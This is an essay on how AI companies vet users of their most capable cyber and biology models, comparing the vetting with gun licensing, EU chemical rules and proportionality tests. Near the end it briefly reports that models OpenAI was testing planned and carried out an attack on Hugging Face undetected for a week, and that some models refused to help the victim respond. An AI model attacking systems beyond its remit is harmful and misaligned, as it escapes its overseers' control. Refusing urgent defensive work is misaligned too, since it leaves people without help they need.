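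New York kept its discretion over who could carry a handgun. Applicants who wanted to carry one for self-defence had to show "proper cause", which the state's courts took to mean a special need that set them apart from the general public. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this requirement was unconstitutional. The majority held that ordinary citizens have a right to carry a handgun in public for self-defence, so a state can't make them prove a special need first.

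The Court accepted that "shall issue" states can require permits, and can make applicants pass background checks and complete training, but it left room to challenge long waits and very high fees. In 2024 a federal appeals court relied on this part of the ruling when it upheld Maryland's permit-to-purchase law.

"Shall issue" laws, which took away officials' discretion to refuse carry permits, may have led to more deaths. Napoletano reports that RAND now finds "supportive" evidence, its highest rating, that these laws increase homicides and violent crime. In 2020 RAND rated the evidence on violent crime as only "limited". Officials may simply have refused so many applicants that fewer people carried guns, so the finding doesn't show that they were good at spotting dangerous ones. Newer laws that drop the carry permit altogether have so far had no clear effect on crime, according to the Rockefeller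 Institute's *Guns in Public*.

Great Britain's system has features of both categories. The Firearms Act requires police to grant a firearm certificate if they are satisfied that the applicant is fit to have the gun, has a good reason and won't endanger the public. This duty resembles "shall issue", but police have to use a lot of judgement in deciding who is "fit" and what counts as a "good reason". The Home Office made its guidance statutory after inspectors found that police forces needed to apply the law more consistently.

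A company that promises AI access to anyone doing "legitimate security research" still has to decide what counts as legitimate. A rule closer to "shall issue" firearm licensing would give access within ten days to any registered security firm that names a responsible employee, shows a contract for the work and has no relevant convictions. Decisions under this rule would be easier to check and appeal, but criminals could also work out how to meet the criteria, perhaps by setting up a firm with a clean record. Some discretion to refuse applicants who meet the criteria therefore seems reasonable, as long as whoever uses it has to give specific reasons.

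*Bruen* doesn't give anyone a right to use an AI system, because the Court based its decision on the Second Amendment right to bear arms. Great Britain has no equivalent right to own a gun. The British Medical Association's *The firearms licensing process*, which summarises the guidance, describes gun ownership as "a privilege, not a right". That description fits access to a tool that writes working cyberattacks much better than it fits access to an ordinary chatbot.

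### Where the comparison with guns breaks down

A gun is made to injure or kill, even if its owner only shoots at targets. AI systems are general tools, and people mostly use them for things like emails, homework and code. If every user had to give a good reason for access, hundreds of millions of them would therefore give harmless ones.

Checking every AI user the way Britain checks firearm applicants would also require a very large staff. Suppose each check takes ten hours of staff time and has to be repeated every five years. Checking a billion users would then take 2 billion hours a year, or about 1.1 million full-time staff. If only one user in a thousand needed a dangerous capability, and only those users were checked, about 1,100 staff would be enough.

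Guns are also countable. A police officer can open a cabinet and check that all three rifles on the certificate are there. If someone copies a model's weights, nothing looks wrong because the original file is still in place. Moving a gun from a permissive state to a strict one means transporting it and taking some risk, but anyone can download an open-weight model from another country in an afternoon. A permit for a closed model can therefore lose its value much faster than a permit for a gun.

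Some of the checks on individual applicants would work better for AI than others. Suppose a security consultant applies for access to a model that will write working cyberattacks. Convictions for fraud or hacking would clearly matter, but a records check would miss the many hackers who have never been caught. A client could act as a referee, and a signed contract could show the consultant's purpose. The closest equivalent to a locked gun cabinet would be a login that requires a physical security key, so that a thief couldn't use the account with only a stolen password.

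The medical report transfers badly to AI access. A doctor's information about depression matters for gun licensing largely because of the risk of suicide, and a depressed consultant isn't obviously more likely to attack a hospital's network. Asking for the report would invade the consultant's privacy and might discourage people in the industry from getting treatment.

A company that hosts a model has a big advantage over the police because it can see how the model is used, whereas they can't see where a licensed rifle is pointing. If a consultant with a contract to test a bank in Leeds starts scanning a power company in Ohio, the host can notice and cut off access immediately, without waiting five years for a renewal.

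### Chemicals that can become explosives

The EU's rules on explosives precursors, ordinary chemicals that people can turn into bombs, are a closer match for AI. Hydrogen peroxide, for example, bleaches hair and disinfects surfaces, and banning it would inconvenience millions of people. Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, instead sets different conditions for different strengths:

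| Hydrogen peroxide | Members of the public |
|---|---|
| Up to 12% | Can buy it without a licence |
| Above 12% and up to 35% | Need a licence, if their country offers one |
| Above 35% | Can't buy it |

A country that doesn't offer licences in effect bans public sales above 12%. Where licences exist, officials have to consider the applicant's need for the chemical, whether a weaker solution or a different substance would work, the legitimacy of the intended use, any criminal record and the storage plans. A licence can last up to three years, and officials can suspend or revoke it.

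Businesses can buy stronger chemicals for their work without this licence, but the seller has to check the buyer's identity, trade and intended use. Sellers must also report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. This duty also covers some chemicals that anyone can buy without a licence, such as acetone, which is in many nail polish removers.

A similar arrangement for AI would require authorisation for dangerous functions and leave the general tool open, much as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Anyone could use a model to write software or learn how encryption works, but only authorised users could use it to build a working attack on a real system. Some functions, such as detailed help with making a biological weapon, might be closed to the public altogether.

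The EU's question about alternatives would be especially useful. If the ordinary version can find the flaw a hospital is worried about and suggest a repair, the hospital doesn't need a version that will also exploit it. But an engineer who has to prove that the flaw is serious before anyone will pay to fix it may need the stronger version.

However, dividing a model's functions is harder than telling 12% peroxide from 13% in a laboratory, because the same code can test a company's defences or break through them. Filters also miss some requests, as OpenAI's tests of Astra showed. Just as someone can buy small amounts of a chemical from several shops, an AI user can split an attack into innocent-looking requests and send them to different companies. Each company would see only part of the plan unless the companies had a way to report suspicious users to one another or to the authorities.

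The evidence that the chemical rules prevent bombings is also weak. The 2013 version didn't stop terrorists from using home-made explosives in Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016, and the EU later tightened it. Bombings are much rarer than shootings, so a study like the one in Connecticut would include very few cases. The rules are therefore more useful as a model for where to put a restriction than as evidence that it will work.

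Open weights are the hardest case for this approach. Unlike a bottle of peroxide, a downloaded model doesn't run out, and its user can remove whatever separates the open functions from the restricted ones. The developer would have to leave the dangerous ability out before release, which would be the equivalent of selling only the weak solution. Moonshot managed this only partly with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

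## How companies vet users of their most capable models

OpenAI and Anthropic now require people to apply if they want a model to write working cyberattacks or help with advanced biology. Both companies built these programmes during 2026 and revised them several times because the models kept improving and the safeguards kept blocking legitimate users.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

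OpenAI's programme began as a way to stop its safeguards from blocking security professionals. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, February 2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". OpenAI can't tell from this request whether the user wants to fix the flaws or exploit them, so it decided to check the user. Individuals could verify their identity online, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed an even more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group.

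At first, OpenAI hoped that few people would have to join. Its filters had cut some accounts off from GPT-5.3-Codex, its best coding model at the time, and joining was a way to regain access. *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's guide for developers, set out a plan to check individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases.

The programme grew anyway. In April, OpenAI announced that it was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. In May it added a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the levels of access differed, using a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites:

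- The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write an attack that used the flaw, but offered to write a scanner that would find affected software.
- For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the attack, along with a vulnerable test server to try it on. It declined to run the attack on a live website.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to attack the live website.

That last request included no proof that the user owned the site or had permission to test it. At the most permissive level, safety therefore depends heavily on which users OpenAI has admitted, what those users have promised, and whether anyone notices if they break their promises.

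In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and released GPT-5.6-Cyber to Red users. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version answered a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95%.

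Blue made so little difference because it removes the filters around the model but not the refusals that the model learned in training. The test also used the kind of request that Blue isn't meant for, so it provides little evidence of Blue's value for analysing malware or checking a repair. It measured how willing the models were to help, not how skilled they were. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into attacks on one test, but worse on another that scored finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes the lower score to shorter reports.

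### Standard, Blue and Red

By late 2026, what a user gets depends on the tier and the model, according to OpenAI's current guide to Daybreak:

| Model | Standard | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Ordinary safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards, with one exception | Reduced refusals |
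| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

Most Blue users get reduced refusals only on models that are at least a step behind the best. The exception is users whose organisation also has Red approval. When OpenAI announced Astra's restrictions in September, it planned to widen access through Blue once it was confident in the model's calibration (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). Three months later, it has done so only for Blue users in organisations with Red approval, which it already trusts with more access.

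Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, hold a paid plan, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. OpenAI also switches off passwords and text-message codes for these accounts. Anyone who loses all their keys and recovery codes may lose the account for good. That burden is reasonable for a tool that criminals would like to steal.

The Red tier is for organisations, although a few individuals have access by exception. It seems to have narrowed since August, when OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals. To apply, organisations describe their security work and what they want the models for. After approval, an administrator must turn Daybreak on for particular people or projects, and the newest models also require it to be turned on for each request. This makes it less likely that an employee's everyday coding agent will accidentally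 run with fewer safeguards.

Payment alone doesn't secure access at any stage. An individual who has paid, shown a passport and set up a security key may still be turned down, and a company that signs a contract still needs approval. Approved users aren't allowed to resell their access or build it into a product for customers.

Security firms that want to serve clients have a separate route, the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. It started in June with GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), and by August its members included Accenture, Cisco and CrowdStrike. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that the security firm keeps control of the model, while its client gets the findings and help with repairs. A hospital with no security staff could benefit from Red this way if it can afford to hire one of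 these firms.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began with far fewer users. In April it gave roughly 50 partners, including Apple and Microsoft, access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, according to Built In's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?*. On June 2 it announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, from industries such as power, water and healthcare.

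Anthropic chose organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if someone broke into it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet security requirements, but the main criterion was how much harm the partner could prevent. This is a sensible way to allocate scarce access, but it favours large organisations, since few small firms make software that 100 million people depend on.

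A small group is easier to supervise, and keeping Glasswing small may not have sacrificed much at first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the partners were finding flaws faster than people could verify, disclose and repair them. More partners scanning the same open-source code would mostly have added to the backlog. But the backlog is a weaker reason to exclude organisations that scan their own software, because they can also repair it. If Anthropic is right that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people will need these tools, 200 partners are at most about one in a thousand of them.

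### Fable and the weaker models behind it

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public. A week earlier, it had written that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that did. It had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but Fable's first safeguards blocked a lot of harmless work, so they seem to have been stronger than they were precise.

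The later versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. They start at the same price, so vetting separates their users. When Fable's filters flag a request, a less capable model usually answers it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* names Opus 4.8 as the substitute for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Developers who use the API have to set up this fallback themselves.

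A false alarm does less harm when the flagged request goes to a weaker model. A programmer whose harmless question looks like hacking still gets an answer, though not the best one, and doesn't have to prove anything. Anthropic said that the filters were triggered in under 5% of sessions at launch. But early tests by security researchers suggested that the filters were broader than Anthropic's description implied, according to longform.social, which reposted coverage of the launch. And if most people never trigger the filters, a rate of 5% could still mean that a security analyst triggers them every morning.

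Anthropic has since narrowed the filters. In September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* told users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cyber filters. This was partly because Fable was now allowed to look for flaws in software, though it still couldn't write attacks that use them. Tests by Anthropic and outside firms had found no critical way around the filters.

The same announcement suggests how much the safeguards reduce performance. On a test of coding work, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. In November, the 5.2 versions were tested on scientific work instead, and the gap was only 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The public version is therefore now nearly as useful as the restricted one for most people, and only a few need to apply for access.

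### Anthropic's three tiers for security work

Those few can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which used to offer only reduced safeguards on weaker models. Since October it has had three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the guide for applicants, sets out the conditions:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
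| Work covered | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks to test defences | Attacks to test critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main security conditions | Multi-factor sign-in, frequently replaced keys | Also background checks and company-controlled devices | Also malware protection and single sign-on |
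| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. Some activities are prohibited in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and election interference.

Anthropic publishes a list of the evidence it wants from applicants for Red Team Access. An established security firm can show, for example, a professional accreditation or recent credit for a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference or similar document.

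This comes fairly close to a "shall issue" rule for gun permits, since applicants can read the list and know what to collect. But Anthropic warns that having the right evidence doesn't guarantee approval. An earlier version of the guide listed further grounds for refusal, such as the risk that a government could force an organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

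The rule about a company's age is easy to check, but it probably does more to delay honest newcomers than to stop anyone determined. A firm that three skilled testers set up eight months ago, with no accreditation or CVE credit, would have to wait another four months to qualify for Red Team Access, although it might get Defense Access within days. A criminal could get around the rule by buying a dormant company registered two years ago, but would still need certified testers and a client reference, which are much harder to fake than a company's age.

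At first, approval covers only the applicant's own systems. A firm that wants to use Claude on its clients' systems needs separate permission for each service it sells.

### Access for biologists

Access for biology has widened more slowly. Fable 5 launched with filters that caught many ordinary medical and school-level questions. By September, Anthropic reported that its newer filters fired 85% less often on such harmless questions, but professional research questions still went to the Opus models.

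A researcher limited to a weaker model may lose a lot. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, an early step in developing many drugs. Nearly half of its designs worked in tests at outside laboratories, compared with 10% to 15% typically in the field.

Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government to give vetted researchers access to Mythos, with safeguards designed for their work. In August, the company announced that it had enrolled the first participants. The programme was still invitation-only in September, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, but researchers can now apply.

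Approval for cybersecurity work doesn't loosen the biology filters. That seems right, because a certificate in testing networks is no evidence that someone should have help with biological viruses. But a company that makes both medicines and medical software may have to go through two sets of checks.

### Checking people, checking requests and limiting numbers

Daybreak mainly checks the person, Fable checks the request, and Glasswing limited the number of organisations. Each approach places the burden on different people.

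Checking requests bothers almost no one with ordinary needs, and it doesn't require proof of identity. However, a filter that relies only on the words of a request can't distinguish a consultant with a signed contract from a thief who types the same thing, so it has to either help both or hinder both. Checking people can separate them, but it reduces privacy somewhat, causes some delay, and can't predict what an approved person will do next month. Limiting the number of users makes a leak less likely and supervision easier, but it excludes nearly everyone who could benefit.

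A company can also keep the model and give customers only its results. Since August, Anthropic has run Mythos inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. The customer can't ask Mythos for anything else. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can steer the model directly. With this design, a company could serve many small organisations without much vetting. It suits routine repairs best, but a researcher with an unusual problem will still need the model itself. A list of flaws is useful to an attacker, so the company has to make sure customers scan only code they own.

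By late 2026, both companies had combined these methods. OpenAI filters requests from its ordinary users, and Anthropic admits individuals it would not have considered for Glasswing.

### Who decides which defenders are well equipped

OpenAI has made the strongest public case for giving many people access. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that access should depend on "clear, objective criteria", such as identity checks, which software can increasingly apply automatically. The company doesn't think it is practical or appropriate for anyone to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Attackers are already trying out AI, and every organisation with a computer network is a possible target, including small ones that would be left off a list of 50.

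Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters in April that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. His position contrasted clearly with Anthropic's at the time. The argument is a good one, because a bank and a village clinic both need to find their security flaws before attackers do.

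But OpenAI still uses its own judgment to choose who gets access. It considers, for example, an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which is hardly an objective criterion. Researchers who work alone can't apply for Red, however skilled they are. Anthropic started with a hand-picked group but now gives applicants clearer rules than OpenAI does. By December, its list of accepted evidence for its middle tier was more specific than anything in OpenAI's guide.

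Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that security firms, which used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. If one firm can find flaws that its rival's tools miss, customers will move to it, and the AI company will have helped decide which firm survives.

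The AI companies also have money at stake. Forlini reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive tools as a critical source of revenue, and a large consultancy is worth more to it than a two-person firm. This doesn't show that OpenAI favours big customers when it reviews applications, but an outsider can't easily tell whether it does. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers what a model can do but not who gets access to it.

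### A million applicants

Even a company with no favourites would make mistakes. Suppose a million people apply for a model with reduced refusals, and 100 of them plan to misuse it. The company's check catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 2% of everyone else:

| | Malicious | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 999,900 |
| Rejected | 90 | 19,998 |
| Admitted | 10 | 979,902 |

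The check cuts the number of malicious users from 100 to 10, but it also turns away about 222 legitimate applicants for every malicious one it rejects. A rejection is therefore very weak evidence that an applicant is malicious, and companies shouldn't share lists of rejected applicants as if they were lists of criminals.

Appeals would help most of the 19,998. Suppose everyone who is rejected appeals, and the reviewers let in 95% of the legitimate applicants but also 10% of the malicious ones. About 19,000 people would get the access they should have, but nine more malicious users would get in too, raising the total from 10 to 19. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage each malicious user could do, so a company might reasonably make appeals easier for Blue than for Red.

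Letting people reapply raises the chance that a malicious applicant gets in. Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants try again after seven days. If malicious applicants had an independent 10% chance of passing each time, about 41% of them would get in within five attempts (1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41). In practice the attempts aren't independent, because the same weak evidence should fail for the same reason, and reviewers can look at earlier applications. They should do so, given how much repeated attempts could otherwise raise the risk.

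The easiest way to improve vetting is to reduce the number of applicants. If the ordinary model is good enough for most work, perhaps only 10,000 people will apply for more access. If the same 100 malicious people are among them, the check still admits 10 of them, but it wrongly rejects only 198 legitimate applicants. Narrowing Fable's filters reduces the burden of vetting in the same way, because fewer people need an exemption.

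The 90% is the most doubtful number in the example. An identity check stops people who won't give their real name, but not a criminal with a clean record and a valid passport. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI agents against about 30 targets, according to Fortune (2026). A group like that could probably apply through a real company with real employees. A single average would be misleading because the check may catch nearly all careless applicants and hardly any of the most dangerous ones.

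### Why monitoring continues after approval

Companies have reason to keep monitoring users after approving them, both because 10 malicious users got in and because legitimate users' accounts can be stolen. If each of the 979,902 legitimate users has a 1 in 100,000 chance of having their account stolen in a given year, thieves will take over about 10 accounts a year. That would add about as many malicious users each year as the original check let through, and no improvement to the application form would stop them. Security keys make such thefts less likely, and monitoring can catch some of the thieves who succeed.

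Monitoring can also reveal that an approved user is using the model for a purpose other than the one on their application. Under its guide, Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that violates its policies.

Monitoring requires records, but records of security firms' work can contain their clients' secrets. Anthropic normally keeps data from Mythos and Fable for 30 days to look for misuse. Some organisations are exempt and can, for now, use the Cyber Verification Program without Anthropic retaining their data. The exemption protects their clients but makes problems harder to investigate afterwards.

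Anthropic plans to store the data in the customer's own cloud, where automated checks would run on it. By default, the customer's staff would do any human review. This is a sensible compromise for an honest customer worried about one bad employee. It is less reassuring if the customer itself is misusing the model, so the automated checks would have to alert Anthropic as well.

Monitoring also flags some legitimate users by mistake. If it flagged one in a thousand each year, it would interrupt about 980 people, some of them perhaps while responding to an attack. A provider could first pause the suspicious task and ask for an explanation, and close the account only if the answer is poor or the danger is immediate.

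### Known failures and published results

Anthropic reports that rivals trying to copy a model's abilities often use thousands of fake accounts. An identity check makes this much more expensive, since each account then needs a real person with an identity document. The check doesn't stop that person from giving an approved account to someone else or selling access to it.

Both companies forbid this, and some of their rules make it harder. Anthropic's API console counts the users in the company's two higher tiers. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until the number comes down. Only members of the team named in the application can join. But a seat count can't detect two people using the same login.

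The most serious failure so far was the attack on Hugging Face in July. Models that OpenAI was testing planned and carried it out, and OpenAI didn't know about it for a week, according to Forlini. Checking customers' passports could not have prevented the attack, because no customer was involved. OpenAI responded with more monitoring of its agents and better-isolated test environments, which are conditions on its own access to its models.

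Anthropic's models were among those that refused to help Hugging Face respond to an attack, which exposed a weakness in vetting. An organisation under attack can't always wait even two days for a review. Companies could deal with this by approving likely targets in advance, or by offering short-term emergency access with close monitoring.

OpenAI reports that its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's core that could let an attacker gain extra privileges. They also found two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could combine. An executive at SpecterOps, an approved customer, told OpenAI that in under a day the model had finished work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. Together with the 10,000 flaws from Glasswing, these results are good evidence that restricted models help defenders, but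 not that the vetting keeps attackers out.

To judge how well companies vet users, outsiders would need to know how many applicants each company rejects, how many of those later succeed on appeal, and how many approved users it removes for misuse. The companies' announcements of their access programmes give at most the number admitted. Even complete figures would leave out the malicious users whom nobody caught. A regulator could estimate how many there are by sending in test applicants with invented firms and forged references, much as inspectors send teenagers into shops to try to buy alcohol, and counting how many get approved.

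## Proportionality: testing whether a condition is justified

A check that keeps out most malicious applicants can still be a bad rule if a milder one would work just as well, or if honest users lose more than anyone gains. Courts in Germany, Canada, South Africa and elsewhere use the proportionality test to check for these problems when a government restricts a right. The test doesn't bind OpenAI or Anthropic, but its questions are worth asking about their access conditions too.

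### The four steps

1. **Legitimate aim.** The government must have a goal that it is allowed to pursue, such as preventing crime. Punishing a critic doesn't count.
2. **Suitability.** The measure must help to achieve the aim, at least a little.
3. **Necessity.** No milder measure would achieve the aim equally well.
4. **Balance.** The gain must be worth what the restricted people lose.

A measure has to pass every step of the test. Prussian courts developed parts of the test in the 19th century to restrain the police, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court later applied it to laws passed by parliaments. The court's *Pharmacy* judgment of 1958 concerned Bavaria's refusal to let a pharmacist open a shop because the area already had enough pharmacies. Bavaria feared that too much competition would make pharmacists careless with medicines. The court accepted public health as an aim, but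 ruled that the state had to try milder rules before limiting the number of pharmacies.

It distinguished rules on how people do a job, qualifications they must earn, and limits they can do nothing about, and it required stronger reasons for each than for the one before. The same ranking works for AI. A ban on writing malware restricts how people use a model, an exam requirement makes access depend on a qualification they can earn, and a nationality rule excludes people whatever they do.

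The EU's Court of Justice adopted proportionality as well. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights now requires limits on rights to be proportionate, have a basis in law, and leave the core of the right intact.

### Alexy's account of balancing

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy gave the best-known explanation of the test in *A Theory of Constitutional Rights* (1985). He treats rights as principles that the state should fulfil as far as possible. Suitability and necessity rule out restrictions that are useless or needlessly harsh, because dropping them helps someone without hindering the aim. Balancing starts when no such improvement is left. The more a measure damages one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one.

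Alexy rates both sides as light, moderate or serious. Making tobacco companies print health warnings interferes only lightly with their freedom to trade, while the danger to health is serious, so the warnings are easy to justify. He later turned this into a formula. If the competing principles are equally important in the abstract, it comes down to:

W = (I₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × R₂)

I₁ is the importance of what the measure protects, and I₂ is the damage it does to the restricted right. Each scores 1 if light, 2 if moderate and 4 if serious. R₁ and R₂ are the reliability of the evidence for I₁ and I₂, with 1 for certain, ½ for plausible and ¼ for merely not obviously false. The measure passes if W is above 1 and fails if it is below 1. At exactly 1, Alexy leaves the choice to the legislature.

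The main objection is that the two sides share no common scale. US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia complained in 1988 that weighing such interests was like judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Nobody knows how many people's privacy equals one prevented attack on a hospital, and scoring each a 2 or 4 doesn't help us find out.

Alexy replies that judges compare how much privacy and safety each matter under the constitution, rather than comparing the two directly. People can often roughly agree on that. For example, hardly anyone thinks that a printed warning hurts a tobacco company as much as lung cancer hurts a smoker.

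This works for easy cases. In harder ones, one reasonable judge could rate a loss of privacy as light and another could rate the same loss as serious, which would change W fourfold. The formula is therefore more useful for finding which rating a conclusion depends on than for reaching the conclusion. It also seems wise to settle as much as possible at the necessity step, which depends more on facts because it compares two ways of achieving the same aim.

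### How strict scrutiny and the capability principle differ

Under strict scrutiny, the American test that Montana's right-to-compute law resembles, courts also consider whether a milder measure would work. But the government's aim must be compelling, and US courts use the test only for certain rights and certain kinds of discrimination. Proportionality covers more restrictions and allows more aims, and it adds a separate step for weighing a restriction's harms against its benefits.

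Suppose the only way to prevent one deadly attack a century was to stop everyone under 30 from programming with AI. Preventing deaths is a compelling aim and nothing milder would work, so strict scrutiny, at least on paper, leaves no obvious place to object that the burden is too great for the benefit. A judge applying proportionality could accept both points and still reject the rule at the last step. In practice the two tests differ less, because American judges can consider a rule's burden when they decide whether its aim is compelling.

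Toh and Jain argue that access should narrow as capability grows. This principle is looser than either test. It would support a passport check for a stronger model without requiring anyone to consider whether refusing a few kinds of request would be enough. It also doesn't identify an aim for the restriction, since the model may have improved only at something harmless, such as translating French.

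### Mill's poison register

Mill considered a similar problem in *On Liberty*, where he asked how far the state could restrict the sale of poisons to prevent murder. He thought the state could ban poison if people bought it only for murder. But people also bought it for innocent purposes, and a restriction aimed at murderers would affect those buyers too.

Mill accepted compulsory warning labels on poisons, because no buyer could wish not to know that the thing was poisonous. He objected to requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would make poison "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to get for legitimate uses. He preferred a register in which the seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, exactly what was bought, and the buyer's stated purpose. If the buyer had no prescription, the seller might also need a witness.

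Honest buyers would hardly notice this, but a poisoner would find it much harder to escape detection. Britain already had such a rule for arsenic, under an Act of 1851.

An AI provider could easily keep such a register, since its computers handle every request. But a register deters only people the police can reach. A Victorian poisoner probably lived near the chemist's shop, while a ransomware gang may be abroad and out of reach. Mill's preference for records over permission is therefore more convincing for a tool used by identifiable local customers than for one that criminals can use from other countries.

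### Ranking the milder measures

From least to most restrictive, the usual options for an AI system are roughly these:

| Measure | What an honest user loses | Whom or what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A few seconds | Anyone who means to do harm |
| Usage limit | Long or frequent tasks | Harm that takes only a few requests |
| Refusal of particular requests | Help with those tasks | Disguised requests |
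| Record-keeping | Some privacy | People who don't expect to be caught |
| Identity check | Anonymity | Criminals with a clean record |
| Approval | Time, and sometimes access | Well-prepared impostors |
| Prohibition | All use | People who get the tool elsewhere |

The order of severity can change with the details. A company that stores every conversation for ten years may intrude more than one that checks a passport once and deletes the copy. Refusing requests for test attacks amounts to a prohibition for a security researcher whose whole job is writing them.

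A stricter measure fails the necessity step only if a milder one would work equally well. Suppose a register would prevent 60% of attacks that use a certain tool, and an approval scheme would prevent 90%. The register doesn't make approval unnecessary, because it would prevent fewer attacks. The balancing step is where we decide whether preventing the additional 30% is worth the extra burden.

### Identity checks for every chatbot user

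Suppose a government required everyone to show an official identity document before using any chatbot. It might want to trace criminals and keep children away from adult services. Both aims are legitimate, and the checks would help a little with each. They would make some fraudsters easier to find, but others would use stolen documents or download an open-weight model.

The law would probably fail the necessity test. A provider could refuse dangerous requests from everyone and check identity only when somebody wanted those refusals lifted. That would prevent most of the serious misuse that a universal check could prevent, while letting people who ask about recipes or their divorce stay anonymous. To protect children, a provider needs to know a user's age but not their name. Age checks sometimes mistake adults for children and children for adults, but a government could accept several ways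 of proving age and require an identity document only as a last resort.

European courts have ruled both ways in similar cases. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down an EU law that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications, partly because the law covered people without even a remote link to serious crime. A universal check on chatbot users is open to the same objection, since it would also cover people with no such link.

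But in *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a German law that required phone companies to record the identity of people who bought prepaid SIM cards. The court considered the interference with privacy fairly limited because the companies had to store only basic details such as a name, address and date of birth. A government could argue that a register of chatbot users would be no more intrusive, but a chatbot account may hold years of conversations about someone's health, marriage and politics, and the identity check would attach a verified name to all of them. A rule that kept verified names separate from conversations would be more likely to be found proportionate.

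The law would also burden users heavily. If a billion people each spent five minutes on a check, that would take about 83 million hours, or some 46,000 years of full-time work. If 1% of them had no suitable document, 10 million people would lose access. Many others might stop asking questions they would be embarrassed to have linked to their names. The law would help only against the few criminals who use an ordinary chatbot under their own identity and aren't stopped by its refusals. It should therefore fail the balancing step too.

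### Approval for hacking models with reduced refusals

Requiring approval to use a model that will write working cyberattacks is much easier to justify. Preventing attacks is a legitimate aim, and checking applicants helps because it keeps out careless criminals, even if it doesn't keep out the most skilled ones.

The milder measures are less effective here. A warning won't stop someone who wants to break into a hospital. A usage limit helps little when one successful attack can do most of the damage. Refusing the requests would defeat the purpose of this version, which the user needs because the ordinary one refuses. Records and an identity check come closest, and would be enough if the provider always noticed an attack in time and the police always found the attacker. Neither always happens, so asking about the applicant's work and authorisation adds protection.

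Requiring approval places little burden on most people, as long as the ordinary model remains good at finding and repairing flaws. The burden is heavier for an independent researcher whom a company turns away, but a serious attack can harm thousands of people who never agreed to the risk. The requirement therefore seems proportionate in general.

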